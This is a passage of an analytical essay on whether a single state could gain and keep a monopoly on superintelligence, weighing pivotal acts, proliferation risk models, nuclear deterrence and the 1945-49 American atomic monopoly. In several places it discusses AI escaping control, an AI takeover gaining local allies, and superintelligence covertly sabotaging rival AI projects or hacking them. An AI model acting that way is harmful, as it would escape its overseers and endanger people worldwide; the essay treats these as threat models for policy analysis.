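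Yudkowsky comes close to arguing against a monopoly, although the pivotal act, taken alone, looks like the clearest argument for one. An AI able to stop the other projects, for example by hunting down every GPU, could also kill everyone, and he thinks nobody is on course to make such a system safe. The pivotal act is therefore a reason to race only if you believe that the first builder could control its AI and some later builder couldn't. A long lead spent on safety might create that difference, but a close race probably wouldn't.

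In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the world lets every project continue, one of them will probably build unsafe AGI. But he disagrees that the first builder must therefore stop the others by force. He argues that well before AGI, a developer will have surprising capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders, who may then help bring in regulation.

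Critch also thinks merely planning a pivotal act does harm. The plan attracts staff who are comfortable attacking other people's property and who may turn on one another. They will feel pressure to act before competitors can defend themselves. People who leave tell rivals about the plan, and those rivals then fear for their own safety and hurry. Critch does want humanity to be able to destroy the hardware of a runaway AI in an emergency, but wants someone other than AGI developers to prepare for that.

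Critch had companies in mind. The worries about recruitment and private property apply less to a government, which already has armed forces and some accepted authority to use them. But the worry about frightened rivals is more serious, because a government's rivals include nuclear powers.

Some of Critch's readers replied that "humanity should do it" isn't a plan if the institutions concerned can't be persuaded. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch proposed that many states and companies each install part of an "AI immune system", made up of a much more secure internet and devices that disable rogue AI hardware with electromagnetic pulses. Yudkowsky asked in the comments who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. These are fair questions, because even if twelve governments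 ran the scheme together, they would still be coercing the countries that refused. But if the scheme needed all twelve to take part, any one of them would find it harder to use it to build an empire.

### How much the number of holders matters

A simple model makes the argument from numbers more precise. Suppose there are n holders, and each has a probability q of causing a catastrophe in any given year, whether by attack, escalation or accident. One holder gets through a year safely with probability 1 − q. All n holders get through T years with probability (1 − q)^(nT), so the risk of at least one catastrophe is

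1 − (1 − q)^(nT).

The table gives the risk over 50 years if q is 0.5 per cent and if defences cut it tenfold, to 0.05 per cent. These values are invented because nobody knows the real ones.

| Holders | 50-year risk, q = 0.5% | 50-year risk, q = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 2% |
| 2 | 39% | 5% |
| 5 | 71% | 12% |
| 20 | 99% | 39% |

A monopoly is attractive because going from twenty holders to one greatly reduces the risk. But defences that cut the risk from each holder tenfold lower the total risk as much as removing nine holders out of ten. With such defences, twenty holders pose the same risk as two without them, and five pose less risk than one without. A short monopoly does little to reduce the risk. If one state held superintelligence alone for ten years and twenty holders followed, all at the higher value of q, the 50-year risk would still be 98 per cent.

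The model assumes that the holders' risks are independent. If they aren't, it could overstate or understate the danger of wide spread. If every project uses the same training method and the method has a hidden flaw, all the systems may fail together. In the extreme case, twenty holders are then no more dangerous than one, and a monopoly would not reduce the risk. If the main danger is war between holders, the risk depends more on the number of pairs of holders than on the number of holders. Two holders make one pair and twenty make 190, so the model would understate the danger.

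The basic model also assumes that the risk stays constant. The risk might rise as AI invents cheaper weapons, or fall as defences improve and holders learn to coexist. If it started at 0.5 per cent and halved every five years, twenty holders would produce a 50-year risk of about 54 per cent instead of 99. That is still terrible, but most of the danger would come in the first decade, so a temporary restriction would help much more than in the basic model.

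Finally, the model leaves out retaliation. Fear of punishment could make each of twenty holders far more careful. A sole holder has nobody to fear, so its q might well be higher than that of each of the twenty, and it might abuse its power in ways that deserve to count as a catastrophe. If deterrence kept each of twenty holders at 0.05 per cent a year, a monopolist would have to stay below about 1 per cent a year to be the safer choice. But retaliation can also turn one holder's limited attack into a general war.

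The holders would also differ. The first few would probably be governments with a great deal to lose, but later ones might include cults. This makes late spread worse than the model implies, which is more a reason to stop at a few holders than to insist on one.

### When attack is easier than defence

A monopoly on superintelligence is more attractive when many actors would otherwise have it, attack is easier than defence, deterrence is weak, and societies have little time to adapt. If any one of these conditions is far from being met, a world where several actors have superintelligence may be tolerable. The falling cost of AI makes it plausible that many actors would have it, but the other conditions are less certain.

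*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) studies what happens to attack and defence when both sides invest more. It treats the attacker's expected success as a function of both sides' investments, then increases those investments while keeping their ratio fixed. In its models of invasions and of attacks on software, growing investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. A somewhat larger army lets an invader exploit thinly guarded stretches of a border, until the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border. The French defences had not reached that point in 1940. The Maginot Line didn't extend along the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and the German plan took advantage of the gap.

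A simplified version of the software case shows the pattern. Suppose the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw in a program with probability p, independently of each other. The attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it, which has probability p(1 − p). In a program with 100 flaws, the attacker will on average have 9 usable ones if p is 10 per cent, 25 if it is 50 per cent, 9 again at 90 per cent and 1 at 99 per cent. Better AI raises p for both sides, so the number of usable flaws first rises and then falls. The defender is safe only when p is very close to 100 per cent, because even at 99 per cent the attacker has about a 63 per cent chance of having at least one usable flaw.

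Superintelligence might let defenders find and fix every flaw in a piece of software. In a shorter companion article, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's view that this will eventually be possible. They think the same pattern may hold for drone swarms but probably not for missile defence. It seems unlikely to hold for engineered diseases, since nobody can quickly make eight billion people immune.

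These models cover larger quantities of familiar weapons, whereas a superintelligence would presumably invent new ones, whose effects are much harder to predict. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that before the First World War, most analysts failed to notice that machine guns and barbed wire had given defenders a huge advantage, even though armies already had both. To be sure that superintelligence favours attackers, or defenders, we would need more foresight than those analysts had, and about weapons we can't yet inspect.

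An advantage for attackers may also do less harm than it seems. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is much easier. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they must spend heavily to deter each other and fight large wars when deterrence fails. When attack is very easy, wars are likely but tend to be smaller, quicker and cheaper. In this model, then, a shift towards attack does not always make things worse. This is little reassurance about a weapon that could kill most of humanity, because a war fought with it would be large even if it were quick.

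Deterrence works on holders who want to survive and whom others can identify and hurt. Governments usually meet that description, and the nine nuclear states have so far avoided a nuclear war with one another. The apocalyptic residual doesn't meet it, and neither does a group that can release a disease anonymously. Deterrence between states could also weaken if superintelligence let a state destroy an enemy's nuclear forces in one strike. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to such a strike that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They add that even a groundless fear of such a strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis. Overall, deterrence is a decent reason to tolerate a few states with superintelligence, but it gives little reason to tolerate hundreds of private owners.

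### Adapting to the spread

The main alternative to restricting dangerous AI is to make the world more resilient to it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) observe that controlling what developers build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls also hinder good uses. They recommend more effort to reduce the harm a given capability causes at a given level of spread. In the holder-risk model, this means lowering q instead of n.

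In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains why restricting AI gets harder with time. She accepts that advanced AI could help terrorists kill thousands or millions of people. To show how falling costs weaken controls, she imagines that a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. At first, governments would only have to watch large stocks of uranium and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective every year, even if a single superpower ran them.

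Toner proposes that governments use the time between a capability's first appearance and its general availability, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare for what they know attackers will soon be able to do. Power and water companies could overhaul their computer security with help from the best AI. Health agencies could screen orders for synthetic DNA, watch for new diseases, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines and drugs that work against whole families of viruses. Limited restrictions are still useful, since delaying the release of a dangerous model lengthens the buffer. Testing that shows earlier which capabilities are coming also lengthens it.

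The early internet offers some precedent for managing spread through better defenses. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall that self-spreading worms did billions of dollars of damage. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, improved their operating systems and distributed fixes faster, and nobody responded by restricting access to computers. Automated tools that find flaws far better than any unaided human have been free to download for years, and defenders have made better use of them than attackers, partly because defenders know their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that a world relying on nonproliferation alone would be badly exposed if a breakthrough suddenly made training cheap.

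Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the change was rough. For a time attackers had the advantage, and fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading websites. A comparable period with engineered diseases would be much more serious. For biology, they rely on the steps that AI advice can't replace, such as obtaining materials, getting access to equipment and acquiring practical laboratory skills, all of which give governments a chance to intervene. This argument is persuasive for a novice with a chatbot, but less so for a group whose superintelligence can run robots, or can hire and deceive people who already have the skills.

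Defences may also arrive too late. Attackers can use a new capability as soon as they have it, while a hospital or a power company may need years to change its systems. If superintelligence became freely available within a year or two of its invention, the buffer might end before most of the defences were in place. Toner concedes that if several new threats arrive within a few years, "I don't particularly like our chances". Her argument also covers only misuse by people, and she is much less optimistic about adapting to AI that escapes control altogether. However, whoever has superintelligence first could use it to design the defences. That might shorten the research considerably, though somebody would still have to install the new filters and persuade people to take the new vaccines.

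A temporary monopoly would give more time to build defences, but extra time doesn't help against a weapon that no defence can stop. Bostrom notes that a vulnerability closes once protection becomes affordable, and that if protection is impossible, the world stays vulnerable permanently. If a superintelligence could discover such a weapon, preventing its misuse would require controls that never lapse. Nobody knows whether such a weapon is possible. If it isn't, a lead without a monopoly might give enough time to build defences.

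## Whether one state could gain a monopoly and keep it

A state that built superintelligence first would begin with a lead of perhaps a few months over its closest rival. To gain and keep a monopoly, it would then have to extend that lead, turn better AI into wealth and weapons, overcome the nuclear forces of any state that objected, and stop every other project for as long as the danger lasted.

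A monopoly requires all four steps to succeed, so moderate doubts about each one compound. If each step had a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole sequence would have about a 24 per cent chance (0.7^4). The 70 per cent figure is invented, and a very fast intelligence explosion would make every step easier. Still, someone can think each step is likely and reasonably doubt that a monopoly would follow.

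### Widening the lead

In an intelligence explosion, the leader's AI would improve far more in six months than it does now, so a six-month lead would put it much further ahead. The lead would still be six months long if the rival later went through the same acceleration. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study (Sytsma 2026), uses an estimate that better software has recently had the same effect as doubling the computing power behind AI every six months, and that automating AI research could make this three to six times faster. At the old rate, a six-month lead is equivalent to having twice the computing power. It would be equivalent to 8 times the computing power with a doubling every two months, and 64 times with a doubling every month.

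Leaks might not keep pace with a country whose technology is advancing very quickly. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* points out that ordinary spying and gossip happen at a human pace, so if one country's technology advanced a hundred times faster than normal, its ideas wouldn't leak out a hundred times faster. The reader relies on Kokotajlo (2019), *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, which disputes the common view that rivals would stay close behind unless AI improved in one sudden jump.

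This argument is good for ideas that spread through papers and conversations, but much weaker for stolen weights, because a thief who copies the newest model gets everything the intelligence explosion has produced up to that day. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a security scale from 1 to 5, on which level 5 would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at 2 or 3 and doubt that any quick fix could raise them to 4 or 5 within a few months. A state that raced without first securing its weights would widen its lead over everyone except the countries with the best spies.

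The size of the lead needed for a monopoly is also uncertain. There may be no level of capability at which AI beats everything below it, including AI from just one level down, though advocates of racing seem to assume there is. AI at level 30 might overwhelm a country stuck at level 15 but not one at level 28. The leader would then have to open up a very wide gap before anyone copied or rediscovered its work. Extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to push the frontier forward than to catch up with it. AI that finds better algorithms, and so gets better at finding them, could outweigh these diminishing returns for a time, but nobody knows for how long.

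Commenting on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's work, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast change could bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to think AI was exceptional. Such a surprise is less likely now than in 2014, since heads of government discuss AI at summits. Very fast change is still possible, but the faster the intelligence explosion, the more likely the state is to lose control of its AI, and then no state would have a monopoly.

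### Turning better AI into power

The peaceful way to dominate the world would be to outgrow it. Tom Davidson considers this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Economies now grow roughly exponentially, so if two countries grow at the same rate, one that starts eight times bigger stays eight times bigger. AGI could change this. A country could spend its output on AI and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for more AI and robots. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger, and the bigger economy would pull away. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

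Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant that is the same for every country. Suppose that the leader starts with 60 units of output and everyone else has 40 between them. By the time the leader has doubled its output to 120, the others have 60. When the leader has 600, they have 100, and when it has 6,000, they have about 118. The leader's share of world output has risen from 60 to 98 per cent, and it hasn't attacked anybody. Taken literally, the equation makes output infinite at a definite date, so it can only describe growth for a while.

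To outgrow the rest of the world, the leader needs more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, and the countries with the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. But a lead in AI might raise its share above half. Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a comparable gain would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

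Davidson's biggest doubt is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. If German workers built advanced robots with instructions from American AI, the factory and the robots would still be in Germany. American companies would compete to make such deals. An American government that wanted to outgrow Germany would have to forbid them, which would also make Americans poorer. It would also have to stop anyone abroad from taking apart an American robot to copy it. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block copying. He thinks the most likely to try are a group that had seized power in a coup, or the United States and its allies acting together against authoritarian states. Several members of such an alliance would have access to the technology, and any of them might leak it.

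A country that got far ahead might make its position permanent by claiming resources in space, since only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Even if every country took a share in proportion to its economy, a leader with 90 per cent of world output would permanently hold 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, and others could no longer catch up just by copying its technology.

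Sytsma tests whether a short head start fades or grows. In his model, one of two blocs starts 3 to 24 months ahead in the quality of its AI, how widely it uses AI, and its hardware. He ran about 4,000 simulations with different assumptions. In about a fifth, the economies tended back towards parity. In about half, the leader's income was at least a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. The length of the head start mattered less than one might expect, as a 24-month head start produced this gap in about 60 per cent of runs and a three-month one in about 42 per cent. The most important factor was whether AI progress fed on itself, which it did in 96 per cent of the runs that reached the hundredfold gap.

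These percentages are shares of combinations of assumptions, not forecasts. Sytsma drew the number that makes progress self-reinforcing from a range in which five-eighths of the values are positive. A more sceptical range would have produced far fewer runaway leads. The model also assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour and that its owners keep control of it.

Sytsma's results on timing are more useful. Even with self-reinforcing progress, the hundredfold gap took about ten years to appear on average, which is a long time to protect a lead that began as a few months. But a follower that waited too long could do little to prevent that gap. Once the gap had reached fivefold, the strongest package of countermeasures prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12 per cent of the runs with self-reinforcing progress, compared with 93 per cent of the runs without it.

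The leader might gain dominance through weapons sooner than through economic growth. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers making a century of military progress in less than a decade, while robot factories produce billions of drones. He admits that unknown frictions could slow this down, but thinks that armies without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed within years.

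Readers of KatjaGrace's post discussed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as an older case of a small force with better technology. A few hundred Spaniards won each time, but European diseases and many local rebels helped them. Kokotajlo replied in the comments that an AI trying to take over would find local allies too. A state with superintelligence might as well, which makes the example more relevant than it looks. However, neither empire could have quickly destroyed a Spanish city, as some states could do to a rival today.

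Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on a 2023 paper by the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who looked at earlier general-purpose technologies (ones that, like electricity, change most of the economy) and think it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and slow progress in robotics limits how fast anyone can make them.

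James Fearon explains why a lead in AI would take time to become military power in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Even if AI produced a brilliant design for a drone swarm, people would still have to build the factories, and officials and managers who want different things would have to make thousands of small decisions. The armed forces would then have to learn to use the drones. Fearon suspects that the winner will be whoever reorganises its arms industry best, which depends more on its government and society than on its AI. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* considers how AGI could reduce as well as increase the power and influence of Washington or Beijing.

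How long the delay lasts depends on how fast machines can build more machines. Davidson considers an extreme case in which a single company with $1 trillion of factories and equipment tries to overtake the $400 trillion owned by the rest of the world. The company needs nine doublings (2^9 = 512), which would take nine months if its capital doubled every month, or nine years if it doubled every year, Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI. He later added that much faster doublings become more plausible if AI software has already gone through an intelligence explosion.

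Unlike drones, software weapons don't need a factory, so an AI far better than any human hacker could start hacking on the day its training ended. If a lead of only a few months ever proved decisive, it would probably be through hacking, because drones would take too long to build.

### Getting past nuclear weapons

Most countries couldn't resist a state with a large lead in superintelligence, though the nuclear powers might. Aschenbrenner thinks that even a lead of a few months might be enough to overcome their nuclear forces. He expects better sensors to locate even the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers. Millions of mouse-sized drones could then slip across the border and sabotage those forces. If any missiles survived, there could be thousands of interceptors for each one, built by robot factories.

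Fearon disagrees, and begins by explaining why even a small nuclear force is so useful. Before 1945, an invader usually had to defeat a country's army before destroying its cities. A nuclear state can destroy its enemy's cities even while losing the war. North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. It would be just as safe if the American economy were ten times larger, so outgrowing a nuclear power gives a country little leverage over it.

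Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, and a government would care a great deal if it believed a rival's monopoly on superintelligence would end its independence.

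To escape this auction, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed all the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. If the enemy has 100 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the probability of destroying them all is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per launcher, it is still only 90 per cent, which leaves a one-in-ten chance of losing at least one city. A breakthrough in sensors could make the attacks succeed or fail together, so the true odds might be better or worse. Fearon argues that the attacker couldn't find out the true odds. The operation would have thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse it against the real enemy.

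The enemy would also take precautions. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, China could keep its missile submarines in Lake Qinghai and Russia could keep its own in Lake Baikal, where no foreign navy can hunt them. Decoys would multiply the targets. Commanders could take nuclear systems off every network and send orders using random codes printed on paper. Even a superintelligence couldn't predict which plan a general would choose by tossing a coin in private, because it wouldn't have the information to predict the toss. Missile defence also wouldn't stop a bomb that arrived by other means. A state could smuggle small devices into its opponent's country in advance. Worries about American missile defence have apparently already led Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances.

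The weak point in Fearon's argument is that all of these precautions take time. He emphasises the delay between an idea and a working weapon, but defenders face the same delay. A submarine base on Lake Qinghai, for example, would not be finished within six months of an American intelligence explosion. However, the nuclear powers have spent decades preparing their forces to survive a surprise attack, and they can start improving them now. An attack would also have to be almost completely successful, because the defender needs only a few surviving warheads to retaliate. A lead of a few months therefore seems unlikely to defeat the Russian or Chinese deterrent. A lead of five or ten years might, because nobody can say what weapons a superintelligence would have invented by then.

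The leader might not have to disarm its rivals if it could quietly sabotage their AI projects, keeping each act too small to be worth a nuclear war. Fearon argues that a nuclear state can answer any coercion over a vital matter by raising the risk of nuclear war. That response works against an ultimatum, but less well against sabotage that makes a training run keep failing for reasons the engineers can't explain. Covert sabotage is probably the most realistic way for a leader to get around nuclear deterrence, but the victims would eventually notice that their projects always failed.

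### Choosing to stop everyone else

A state that could impose a monopoly might decide not to, and Bostrom gave several reasons in 2014. Governments are usually cautious, and few would stake all their territory on a one-in-ten chance of making it ten times larger. Some have moral limits, and most worry about irreversible, unprecedented acts. The people in charge also have to worry about one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power and exclude the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty might later exclude the remaining twenty-five. Davidson sees the same danger for a trading bloc that outgrows the rest of the world, but thinks a shared ideology could hold the bloc together and that a single country's government could prevent a split.

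Technology could remove some of this reluctance. Conquering the world with nuclear weapons would have been monstrous even when only one country had them, but many more governments would be tempted if they could disarm everyone else without killing anybody. Fear would also be a motive. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, notes that preventive attack could appeal to a state that already has AGI and is determined to keep its advantage. Such a state would have the most to lose if somebody else caught up.

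### Why a leaky technology is hard to monopolise

After building the first superintelligence, the leader needs some time, S, to become able to stop everyone else. If nobody interferes, the second superintelligence is built some time, D, after the first. The leader gets a monopoly only if S is shorter than D.

Theft, open publication and falling costs all shorten D without shortening S, and falling costs probably lengthen S because there are more places to search. If D is six months and S is two years, the winner of the race has superintelligence to itself for six months before others have it too. The central difficulty with the argument for a monopoly is that the easy spread that makes a monopoly attractive also leaves less time to take control. When superintelligence spreads easily, the first state to build it gains a few months unless it suppresses its rivals by force or watches everybody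 very closely.

Keeping the monopoly raises a further problem. Suppose that the monopolist finds and stops each attempt to build superintelligence with probability d. If there are m attempts in all, the chance that it stops every one is

d^m.

If governments and large companies make thirty attempts over a decade, a monopolist with a 99 per cent chance of catching each one has a 74 per cent chance of stopping them all. If the price of an attempt falls so far that there are a thousand, the same monopolist's chance is about 1 in 23,000. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all thousand, it would have to miss only about one attempt in ten thousand. Bostrom made a similar distinction in 2014 between keeping track of the leading project, which a government can do by watching a few well-funded ones, and preventing all unauthorised work, which would also require finding small teams, including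 any that were pretending to write ordinary software.

A state trying to keep a monopoly on superintelligence would have to find rival projects, and so would international inspectors enforcing an agreement. Both could easily find a few enormous data centres but would struggle to find a thousand small projects. A monopoly is therefore easiest to hold in the conditions where an agreement would also work best.

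A treaty needs the consent of the main rivals, who may refuse even when inspection would work. A monopolist can act without their consent, but it loses the access that consent would bring and has to rely on spies, satellites and threats, sometimes against a country with nuclear weapons. The case for preferring a monopoly to a treaty is therefore strongest when the technology is easy to monitor and a rival won't agree to limits. This is almost the opposite of the usual argument, which starts from how hard the technology is to contain.

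### When superintelligence does the policing

One clear exception is that S might be very short if superintelligence itself supplied new means of enforcement. Today a government needs skilled analysts to work out whether a company's code is harmless, and it has few of them. A superintelligence could read all the code it could obtain, compare satellite pictures with electricity bills and shipping records, and break into any project that looked suspicious. Bostrom also imagined a campaign of persuasion so effective that other countries disarmed voluntarily. With tools like these, the first state to build superintelligence might stop everyone else from building it even though the technology was hard to contain, which would remove the conflict between a monopoly's appeal and its durability.

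To keep its monopoly by sabotaging rivals, the leading state would need its tools ready before the second project succeeded. If secrets leak easily, it would have only months, which rules out methods that need a new industry and favours hacking. But hacking works badly against a data centre that is disconnected from outside networks, and a government that feared sabotage would disconnect its own. The leader would then need agents, drones or bombs to reach the building, and would have to use them inside a country that might retaliate with nuclear weapons.

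The tools would also have to keep working. Other countries would look for ways to hide forbidden work, using whatever AI the monopolist allowed them. The monopolist would have to stay well ahead of them, either by improving its own AI or by keeping theirs far below superintelligence. Since a large amount of ordinary computing could be used for forbidden work, the monopolist might have to monitor most of the world's computers indefinitely.

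In 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told a committee that controlling the atomic bomb would require inspectors to go "into every man's house", Time reported. The chemist Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate who spoke after him, thought international inspection could work and did not share his fear for the privacy of the home. Urey was closer to the truth, because making a bomb takes large plants and rare materials, and inspectors can concentrate on those. If superintelligence becomes cheap enough to build, controlling it could require the home inspections Groves described.

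Fearon objects that if we may credit superintelligence with anything the laws of physics allow, every precaution fails by assumption and there is nothing left to discuss. He argues that no amount of intelligence can predict events that depend on vast amounts of hidden information, or remove the conflicts of interest that slow down large organisations. He adds that if the first superintelligence did bring godlike power, racing for it would make little sense, because no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with it.

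That reply is too quick if the alternative is a hostile government with the same power. But it shows that the exception is narrow, because the AI has to be strong enough to police the planet within months and the people in charge have to be able to control it.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest precedent for a monopoly on superintelligence is the US monopoly on the atomic bomb, then the most powerful weapon ever made. It lasted just over four years, from the first US test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949.

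The people who knew most about the bomb disagreed about how long the American monopoly would last. Groves was the only person with access to every part of the Manhattan Project, yet over three months in 1945 he gave three different ranges for how long the Soviets would need to build a bomb, and hedged each one, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. In September he settled on ten years, including three for the science. That December he told a public meeting that the bomb was a problem for their grandchildren. When someone objected that nearly all the scientists who had worked on it disagreed, he replied that they didn't understand the problem.

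Groves had listened mostly to industrialists, and War on the Rocks describes how he grew more confident with each one's testimony. One of the project's plants separated uranium using more than five million parts made from a special porous barrier. An executive named Rafferty estimated that the Soviets would need five years to develop the barrier and at least ten to build such a plant without American knowledge. In 1948, a year before the Soviet test, Groves wrote that the Soviet Union couldn't have built a bomb within a decade even if the United States had sent it the complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered.

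Many scientists expected other countries to catch up much sooner. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American war research, had warned in September 1944 that a capable country could do so in three or four years. The chemist Irving Langmuir told the committee that heard Groves and Urey that secrecy would not save the United States. Time reported his argument that Britain and Russia had already announced atomic programmes and that France, Switzerland and Sweden had the necessary skills. He added that secrecy had already backfired, because the Russians should have realised there was something to hide when the army refused to let atomic scientists attend a meeting in Moscow in June 1945.

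The scientists were right. Houghton, in a study of American atomic intelligence, finds that the Soviet bomb took half the time American intelligence had predicted. Part of the problem was thin evidence. A CIA history shows that the agency based its estimates on what it knew of Soviet science and industry, the past record of Soviet and captured German scientists, and America's own experience. That experience was a poor guide because the Americans had spent much of their time and money finding out which methods worked, and their success showed everyone else that at least one did.

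Soviet physicists had begun on their own. According to Time, the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up a committee on uranium in April 1940. The German invasion halted its work in June 1941, and the work resumed on a laboratory scale after the victory at Stalingrad in early 1943. Ord (2022) describes Soviet spying on the American and British programmes as a dramatic success. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of it. Historians usually think that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two, so without it the monopoly might have lasted five or six years, still well short of Groves's ten.

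The Americans had also tried to control the raw material. During the war, the United States and Britain bought up most of the richest known uranium ore, and Groves believed that the Soviet Union had little of its own. The Soviets mined poorer ore in central Europe and Central Asia, often with forced labour. The shortage delayed them, but they were willing to pay far more for uranium than Groves had assumed.

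The United States got less out of its nuclear monopoly than one might expect. It could protect western Europe while sending most of its soldiers home, and in 1948 it moved B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning during the Soviet blockade of Berlin. But the monopoly didn't prevent the blockade or stop Stalin from imposing communist governments across eastern Europe. Washington neither disarmed the Soviet Union nor stopped its bomb programme. In 1946 it offered to put atomic energy under international control, but Stalin rejected the offer, and it ignored the few people who wanted it to threaten war.

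It's uncertain whether the United States could have done more with its nuclear monopoly. One reader of KatjaGrace's post suggests that it might have dominated the world if it had bombed Soviet cities in the first year and quickly built more weapons. Another answers that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities wouldn't have crippled it, and Stalin might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. The size of the arsenal supports the second reader, because the United States didn't have enough bombs to do decisive damage until its monopoly was nearly over. It had about nine in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and fifty in 1948, and each was hundreds of times weaker than the hydrogen bombs of the 1950s.

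### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The nuclear case is good evidence of how leaders misjudge their lead. Groves had better information than anyone, yet he overestimated how long the Soviets would need to build a bomb by a factor of more than two. He trusted that industrial difficulty and a shortage of uranium would hold them back, much as American officials now trust in the difficulty of making advanced chips. Chips may hold rivals back for longer, but it would be unwise to plan on that, particularly because a rival that sees a working superintelligence will know that building one is worth almost any sacrifice.

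The American nuclear monopoly is also some evidence about what governments do with a monopoly. The United States had a strong reason to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb but didn't try to do it by force. The destruction would have been appalling, and few Americans wanted another war. A state with superintelligence might have less destructive methods, so its restraint is harder to count on. That makes enforcing a monopoly more plausible than it was in 1945, and also more worrying for everyone else.

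The comparison with the atomic bomb fails in several ways, some of which favour a monopoly. An atomic bomb can't help to design a better bomb, so four years of monopoly gave the Americans four years of ordinary progress. Superintelligence could do research, and if it worked ten times faster than people, a six-month lead would be worth five years of ordinary progress. The United States also couldn't see what was happening inside the Soviet Union, whereas a superintelligence might be very good at finding hidden projects. If so, a leader today might be able to secure a lasting monopoly within months, which the United States couldn't do in four years.

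Other differences make a monopoly less likely. It was clear in 1945 who had a working bomb, but AI improves by degrees, so the leader might not know when its advantage was large enough to act on, or how close its rivals were. The United States also had no nuclear-armed rival when its monopoly began, while a state that built superintelligence now would face several countries able to destroy its cities.

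The biggest difference between the atomic bomb and superintelligence is in what a spy can steal. Fuchs gave the Soviets a design, but they still needed years to mine the uranium, build a reactor and separate the plutonium. The stolen weights of a superintelligence would be the finished product, so a rival that already had a large enough data centre could be running it within days.

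## When racing serves a state's interest

If superintelligence leaks easily, both a monopoly on it and an agreement to hold it back are hard to maintain. A state deciding whether to race has to work out which one leaks would damage more.

### One state's calculation

Suppose a government gives its own lasting monopoly a value of 1 and a catastrophe, such as losing control of its AI, a value of 0. Controlled coexistence, in which several states keep superintelligence within agreed limits or agree not to build it, is worth 0.8. A rival's dominance and uncontrolled spread are each worth 0.2. These values are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

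Racing carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the state avoids catastrophe, it has a 60 per cent chance of a lasting monopoly, and otherwise a rival dominates or the technology spreads. Racing is then worth

0.8 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.544.

Restraint carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe. If c is the chance of keeping the spread under control once catastrophe is avoided, restraint is worth

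0.95 × (0.8c + 0.2(1 − c)) = 0.19 + 0.57c,

which is more than 0.544 only if c is above about 62 per cent. A government that gave controls an even chance of working would do better to race.

Suppose the technology spreads more easily than the government thought, and the chance of a lasting monopoly is 30 per cent instead of 60. Racing is then worth only 0.8 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.352, and restraint is better whenever c is above about 28 per cent. The same government should now hold back, even though it has no new reason to think controls will work.

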